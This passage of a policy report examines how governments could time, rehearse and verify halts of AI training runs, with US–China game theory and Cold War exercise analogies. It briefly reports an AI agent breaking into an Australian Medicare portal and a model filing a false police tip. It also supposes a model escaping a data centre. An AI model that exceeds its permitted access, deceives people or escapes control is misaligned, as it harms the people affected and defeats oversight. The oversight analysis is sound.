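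A vague starting point for timing a response can make a slow response look fast. Suppose a monitor flags a model's behaviour at 9 a.m. on Monday. An engineer reads the alert on Tuesday, a manager concludes at noon on Thursday that it is serious, and the company warns the government at 2 p.m. If the clock starts when the company "becomes aware" of an incident, the company can count from the manager's conclusion and report two hours, even though 77 hours passed after the alert. The 24-hour deadline in the health regulations has the same weakness, because it starts only when a country finishes its assessment.

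Measuring from the first log entry that shows the problem is better, because outside evaluators can check it. But a company that searches its logs carelessly will miss early signs and seem to have detected the problem faster than it did. Exercises avoid this because the organisers know exactly when they planted the first sign.

### How long real reports have taken

An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, and the record of the incident is unusually complete. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

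| Event (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Days since the breach |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m.: the agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August: OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m.: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m.: the agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September: they confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
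| About 19 September: the Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI may have found the breach before 12 August, so detection took at most 54 days and notification took at least 29. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company for the delay, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days, but the government's own nine days would also have been far too long in an emergency. The email had gone to an address for public tip-offs, although the agency had a round-the-clock security centre. Australia's AI Safety Institute was among the bodies that waited nine days.

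In the second case, in July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

These delays are a poor guide to how quickly a live alert would be passed on. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, whereas its newer 30-minute rule applies to live alerts. The delays are better evidence of what happens when no alert goes off, and a company can report them only if it reviews its old runs.

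The law sets shorter deadlines for reporting serious incidents:

| Rules | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
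| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 72 hours |

The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI's 29 days exceeded every deadline in the table, although the rules may not have covered a breach of this kind. All these deadlines start only once the developer knows about the incident, so none of them limits how long detection may take. Detection was the longest interval in the Medicare case.

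### Deriving a deadline from the danger

Legislators chose those deadlines for informing regulators. A deadline for stopping a training run should depend on how quickly the run becomes dangerous. If the danger is that a run will pass a computing limit, the time left is:

(limit − calculations already done) ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

A 100,000-chip cluster would reach 10^24 calculations in about seven hours, but data centres have grown since that was the leading size. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the leading data centres had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024 (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, or roughly 10^15 calculations a second). Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has since doubled every seven months.

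In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that the site, one of China's largest, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. They estimated that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest site by computing capacity, has about 14 times as much. The table assumes that a single training run uses the whole site at 40% of full speed.

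| Site | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 | Calculations in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 8.6 hours | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 2024-scale example | 100,000 | 6.9 hours | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.13 million | 37 minutes | 3.9 × 10^25 |

The Horinger estimate is uncertain, and Cottier and Bye's range of 36,000 to 141,000 would put the time there between about 5 and 19 hours. Even if the Colossus 2 estimate were far off, officials would have too little time to complete the first six intervals. A rule that allowed 24 hours just for notification would let a run there reach 39 times the limit before any government had to be told. At the largest sites, governments would therefore have to enforce such a limit by approving each run before it starts or by having software stop it at the limit. If the record kept doubling at the same pace, the 37 minutes would shrink to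 about 18 by mid-2027.

The deadline is much longer if the danger is that a very large run will make a model more capable. If a run planned at 10^27 calculations showed worrying behaviour halfway through, Colossus 2 would need about 61 hours to complete another 10% of it. Governments could spend a full day deciding and still stop the run in time. This deadline would not shrink as clusters grew, provided training runs grew at the same rate.

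The time available for a halt would be shortest if the model were trying to escape or someone were trying to steal it, because a copy could leave the building within minutes. Staff or software on site would have to cut the network connection before any government had time to decide. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system that is confined to data centres, but are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers.

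### The time limits in the draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets several time limits, though they describe its numbers as best guesses. A country that receives a complaint from another would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification, but Scher and colleagues say even five may be too long. If the treaty's council then called for an inspection of a suspected site, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours.

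The time limits matter more for hidden sites than for large clusters, which the treaty would put under continuous monitoring. A site like Colossus 2 could perform almost 200 times the permitted 10^24 calculations in five days, but hidden sites would probably be smaller. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A run at a site of that size would need 69 hours to reach 10^24 calculations, so 24 hours is a reasonable time for granting access, but five days is too long for clarification.

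During the 24 hours, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. These measures would not prevent anyone from sending a model out over a network cable.

The draft article requires a country that discovers a run above the thresholds to report and halt it, but sets no deadline for either. Without one, an exercise could record how long a country took but could not determine whether it had complied.

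### What drill results can prove

A halt requires action from every essential party, which is any party whose failure alone would let the training continue. Suppose there are eight, and each meets its deadline 90% of the time. If their failures are independent, all eight meet their deadlines in only 43% of attempts (0.9^8). To raise that to 90%, each party would have to meet its deadline 98.7% of the time.

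Full compliance becomes less likely as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres. If all of them received an order and each had a 99% chance of obeying on time, the chance that all 99 would obey on time would be 37%, assuming failures were independent. In practice they may not be, because a public holiday could delay several offices at once. If each site's chance stayed at 99%, linked failures would make it more likely that every site complied, but also more likely that many failed together.

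A short run of successful drills is also weak evidence that a party is reliable. If a party fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n drills in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten drills this is 26%, so ten straight passes cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that the party would fail one time in four. Ruling out a failure rate above 10% takes 29 passes in a row, or more than seven years of quarterly drills. The calculation assumes that the party's reliability stays constant, but by then most of the staff who passed the first drills may have left.

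An average response time can hide the most serious failures. If seven parties acknowledge a warning in ten minutes and the eighth takes 12 hours, the average is 99 minutes. That meets a two-hour target, although the eighth party learns of the danger ten hours too late. If the eighth party never replies and the organisers leave it out, the average falls to ten minutes. Organisers should therefore report the slowest essential party's time and record any party that did not answer as a failure. The IAEA's 42% response rate for test messages is also an average and has the same weakness.

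The slowest time is a harsh measure because one broken phone can determine it, and a government that expects embarrassment may stay away from the next exercise. Publishing the time without naming the party would make governments less likely to stay away. The organisers also need to list the essential parties before the drill, or they could later decide that the slowest one was not essential.

### Gaming, false alarms and hasty decisions

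Governments and companies that know what evaluators are timing can improve their times without responding any faster. An automatic reply can acknowledge a warning that nobody has read. A developer can stop a training job and restart it under another name. If evaluators time notification but not detection, staff can put off calling something an incident until they have the message ready. Evaluators can guard against some of this by attaching a condition to each time. For example, they can count a stop only if inspectors find no matching job elsewhere.

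Faster detection usually means more false alarms. If a real emergency occurs once every five years, and the monitors catch every one but also raise four false alarms a year, only one alarm in 21 is real. After 20 false alarms, officials might well dismiss the real one.

Separating a short pause from the decision to halt could allow for both speed and judgment. Software or staff on site would pause the run within minutes, and officials would then have perhaps a day to decide whether to extend the pause. At $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, a day's pause at Colossus 2 would cost about $54 million, and four a year would take up about 1% of the site's running time. That is a small expense for protection against a catastrophe, but it is enough money to tempt a company to make its monitors less sensitive.

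The parties would also have to agree on what happens if the day ends before officials have decided. If the run resumes automatically, a country could restart a dangerous run by stalling. If it stays paused, a country could also stall to block a rival's harmless run.

Officials under time pressure may also act on bad information, as the chairman of the US nuclear regulator did in 2011 when he told Congress that a fuel pool at Fukushima was dry. Exercises should therefore set a time limit for each decision but give no credit for finishing early. Evaluators should also count both halts that the evidence did not justify and dangers that officials failed to act on. In some scenarios, the right answer should be to let training continue. Otherwise, an official who always orders a halt will get a perfect score.

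## Whether rehearsing a halt would reassure or alarm rival states

Rival governments would study a halt exercise closely. Their conclusions would depend on what they already believed about the state holding it and how much that state let them see.

### Why a rehearsal might reassure

A government may sincerely promise to stop AI training and still be unable to do it. A live exercise, in which outsiders watch a developer halt a real training run and restart it, removes much of the doubt about whether it can. The state holding the exercise also learns that it can resume training without losing its work, which makes agreeing to a real halt less frightening.

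Officials who plan an exercise together learn whom to call and how the other side makes decisions. Inspectors who have recorded a building's power draw and network traffic during a practice halt will also have a baseline, so they will notice if the readings differ in a real one. Without a rehearsal, they would be taking those readings for the first time during a crisis.

A rehearsal is better evidence that a state can halt training than that it would. It would be a convincing signal of intent if a state that didn't mean to halt would refuse to pay for it, but a six-hour stop of 100,000 chips costs only about $1.2 million, which such a state might well pay.

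### Why it might alarm

Inspections reveal to a rival where chips are and how companies use them. Satellite images already show the largest sites, so inspecting those gives away little, but inspecting smaller clusters and rented capacity would give away more. China has particular reason to worry. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A list of clusters drawn up for an exercise could show American officials which ones to cut off next.

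Rival states may also take a rehearsal as a sign that a real halt is coming. A halt would leave each country roughly where it stood when it began, so a government that expected one would want to train as much as possible first. Companies might bring their largest runs forward for the same reason.

A state could also use an exercise to deceive its rivals, by stopping one run in front of observers while training continued at a site it had not listed. The observers' favourable report would then help to hide the cheating. Even an honest exercise includes practice at restarting, and a state that can restart a large run in two hours could abandon a real halt just as quickly.

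### The choice as a game

Suppose states A and B can each train at the planned pace and stay ready to stop (hold back) or try to get ahead before any halt (race). The payoffs are illustrative, with A's first in each pair.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

States A and B both do best if both hold back, but each does worst if it holds back alone. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. On average, A gets 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing, so A should hold back only if p is more than two thirds. The same goes for B.

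A joint exercise helps if it raises each state's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back above the level at which it would hold back too. Suppose both estimates are 60%, which is too low, so both states race. They then run a live exercise in which both countries stop training while inspectors watch. Assume that a state that intends to hold back passes 90% of the time, and a state that is hiding work passes 30% of the time. If both pass, each state's estimate rises to (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3), or about 82%, and both hold back.

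The result depends on the quality of the inspection. If a cheating state could pass 70% of the time, a pass would raise a rival's estimate of the chance that the state is honest only to 66%, just short of what is needed. A failure is worse than no exercise because it cuts that estimate to 18%. Since even an honest state fails one time in ten, states should practise at home before they invite a rival to watch.

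A unilateral exercise can do harm even when both states are holding back. Suppose each is 75% sure that the other will keep doing so. A then stops a run without warning or observers and announces a success. B learns almost nothing about A's intentions, since a state that planned to cheat could announce the same thing. But B may decide that a halt is near, which makes a lead more valuable because the halt would preserve it. If B's payoff from racing while A holds back rises from 3 to 3.5, B needs to be 80% sure that A will hold back before it does the same. B is still only about 75% sure, so it races. A sees this and races too, and each ends up with 2 instead of 4.

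The main disagreement is about the payoffs. If racing against a state that holds back is worth more than 4, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, and reassurance is useless. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world will value racing that highly. But even modest reassurance could be enough if racing is worth less, as it will seem to anyone who expects an uncontrolled model to harm the winner too.

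### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83, in which NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in November 1983, is the best-known case of an exercise that may have frightened a rival. Miles's *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021) describes the exercise's fictional war, which began among proxies in Yemen and went on to the fall of Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. Historians have disagreed even about the dates. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) uses an American after-action report to correct an account that dated the exercise from 2 to 11 November, showing that it began on 7 November.

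In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the exercise might have put US relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". It thought Soviet military leaders might have feared a real attack under cover of the exercise, and that some Soviet forces were preparing to strike first or hit back. Sceptics say the exercise was too routine to frighten anyone, but the National Security Archive (2013), a research group in Washington, identified at least four components that earlier exercises had lacked.

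Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, draws on Warsaw Pact records to reach the opposite conclusion. Warnings from Project RYaN, Moscow's intelligence programme for spotting preparations for an attack, had supposedly caused the panic. Miles found that the programme was nowhere near operational at the time, and that the Pact's observers followed the exercise calmly.

The two accounts may partly describe different people. Commanders in East Germany could have readied aircraft as a precaution while the leaders in Moscow expected no attack. On the evidence so far, Able Archer is a poor basis for claiming that exercises nearly start wars, and better evidence of how hard it is to know what a rival thought. American intelligence reports from 1983 and 1984 drew varied conclusions about Soviet anxieties, and the board was still offering its own interpretation six years later. If a government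 held a halt exercise and heard no complaint from Beijing or Washington, it could not assume that nobody was worried.

How a state responds to a rival's reaction also matters. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, learned that Soviet forces had raised their alert and advised against raising NATO's in response. The equivalent in a halt exercise would be choosing not to speed up training even if a rival appeared to be doing so.

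### Advance notice and observers

European states, the United States and Canada have rules for making exercises less alarming. Under the Vienna Document of 2011, a state must give 42 days' written notice of a military exercise involving at least 9,000 troops, and must invite observers if there are at least 13,000. If the troops themselves get no warning of the exercise, the state has to notify others only when it starts, and need not invite observers unless it lasts more than 72 hours.

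Russia took advantage of both the exception and the thresholds. It held large snap exercises from 2013 on. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for an exercise called Zapad, just under the number that would have required observers, while Western officials estimated several times as many. In February 2022 the two countries held another exercise in Belarus and said it too fell below the thresholds. Ukraine used the document's procedure for questioning unusual military activity, which gives the other state 48 hours to reply. Russia did not reply, and on 24 February its troops invaded Ukraine from Belarus and elsewhere.

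Rules on notice help states that want to avoid misunderstandings, and a refusal to explain an exercise is itself a warning, but the rules cannot stop a state that wants to mislead. They also conflict with unannounced live stops, which test staff better. To surprise the staff but not the rival, a government could tell the rival the week and the site in confidence and let the outside evaluators choose the hour. In 1989 Washington and Moscow made a similarly modest agreement to give each other 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise with heavy bombers each year.

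### Statistical studies of exercises

Kuo and Blankenship's *Deterrence and Restraint* (2022) studied multinational military exercises from 1973 to 2003. It used a two-stage statistical model because countries often exercise when they already expect trouble, which can make exercises look like the cause of conflicts that were coming anyway. Exercises in general did not escalate conflict, and exercises between allies made escalation less likely. Kuo and Blankenship's explanation is that an alliance both deters the adversary and restrains the partner.

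The Korean peninsula is a harder test, because North Korea regularly denounces American and South Korean exercises as preparations for war. D'Orazio (2012), in *War Games*, compared the timing of the exercises with data on North Korean statements and actions, and found no systematic escalation in response. Cha, Lee and Lim, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found a similar result for the spring exercises from 2005 to 2016. Relations in the weeks before an exercise predicted what happened afterwards better than the exercise itself did.

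These results are evidence against the idea that exercises automatically provoke rivals. They provide much less evidence about whether exercises reassure rivals, because nearly all the exercises studied were held by friendly states while an adversary watched. A joint halt exercise would instead have the adversaries take part together.

### Hotlines that nobody answered

Berkowitz reports that some people have likened the new US–China incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Earlier lines between the two countries have a poor record. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter on 1 April 2001, the US embassy in Beijing could not reach the right Chinese officials for hours. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, the White House's senior official on Asia, complained that hotlines to China rang endlessly in empty rooms. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a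 Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

In 2021, a military exercise led North Korea to stop using its hotlines with the South. It had reopened them on 27 July but stopped answering two weeks later, on the day that American and South Korean forces began preliminary drills.

The equipment worked in these cases, but officials either lacked permission to answer or stayed silent in protest, so a test call during a calm period would not have predicted the failure. The Indian and Pakistani directors of military operations did use their line to agree on a ceasefire in May 2025, but by then both governments wanted one. The United States and China could agree beforehand that answering an AI alert concedes nothing, and that neither will suspend the channel over a dispute about chips or Taiwan. They should then keep testing it during such disputes.

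### Force and restraint

Rehearsing a halt is less likely than a military exercise to cause a false alarm like the one alleged during Able Archer in 1983, because military exercises rehearse something rivals fear, and nobody fears that a competitor will suddenly stop training. Rival states would fear that the other side won't halt as rehearsed, so the Vienna Document's troubles with undeclared troops are more relevant than Able Archer.

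If a halt exercise also covers enforcement, such as one country practising how to cut off another's chips or disable its data centres, it becomes a rehearsal of force, and the target would be right to see it that way. Organisers should keep enforcement out of any exercise they want a rival to trust.

Arms control offers a closer comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but for years they disagreed about how to verify compliance. In August and September 1988, each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion. Negotiators then settled the verification rules, and the treaty came into force in December 1990. The joint measurements probably helped, but it is hard to say how much because relations were already improving quickly.

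### The United States and China in late 2026

Neither government has publicly proposed rehearsing a halt. Their statements after the autumn summits do give some idea of how each would read one.

Before the talks on 24 September, President Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails, though out of context the words could also describe a freeze. President Xi told him that the right course was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

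On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries' new AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would be a natural starting point for a joint exercise.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions made with AI. Xinhua's account mentions human control of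 AI in general but no military agreement. Bessent also called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Each side therefore has a reason to distrust a halt. China could see it as an American attempt to make the United States' lead permanent. Asia Times reported that when Washington first sought AI talks in the summer, Chinese state media and commentators said the United States was afraid of losing the race and would tighten its controls anyway. The new chip restrictions, which came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, will have strengthened that view. American officials could suspect that China would use a halt to catch up at hidden sites.

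Agreed wording may not help much. Liu, of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of their May summit and found that both promised "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. An exercise has an advantage over agreed wording because officials who have to act on a phrase soon discover that they understand it differently.

### Three ways to hold the exercise

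| Format | What a rival learns | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Joint exercise | How the other side's officials decide, and what they think the rules mean | A failure is visible to both, and either can walk out |
| Parallel national exercises with observers | Whether a particular site can stop and restart | The host shows its best site, or one side cancels after the other has gone first |
| Exercise run by a third party | Whether the inspection methods work | The rivals learn little about each other |

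Joint exercises suit the parts of a rehearsal that involve few secrets, such as test calls and a tabletop with invented companies. China's participation in the IEA's oil exercises shows that it will rehearse an emergency with Western governments when it has a practical interest, although taking part did not commit it to anything later. Participants in a joint tabletop might well disagree about what justifies a halt, and it would be better to discover that in an exercise than in a real emergency.

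For live stops, parallel exercises are more realistic. Each government would keep control of its own site and decide what observers could bring in, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988. The two stops should happen on the same day, or in small matched steps, so that neither side gives away information without getting some in return. Observers would still learn only about the sites they visited.

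A third party could hold the sensitive readings and report only whether training had stopped. It could begin this work before a treaty existed. In 2014 the organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban sent inspectors to Jordan for five weeks to search for signs of a simulated nuclear test, although the treaty was not in force and neither the United States nor China had ratified it. No comparable body exists for AI. An exercise hosted by a neutral country with few large clusters would also share the weakness of Morocco's nuclear exercise, which simulated an emergency that mattered less to the countries with reactors.

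It makes sense for Washington and Beijing to start with joint calls and tabletop exercises while a third party trains inspectors, and then to hold observed training halts in both countries. Each government can run domestic drills before then, as long as it tells the other beforehand about any drill that actually halts training. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they could agree there to give each other this notice. Such an agreement would not oblige either country to hold a live halt.
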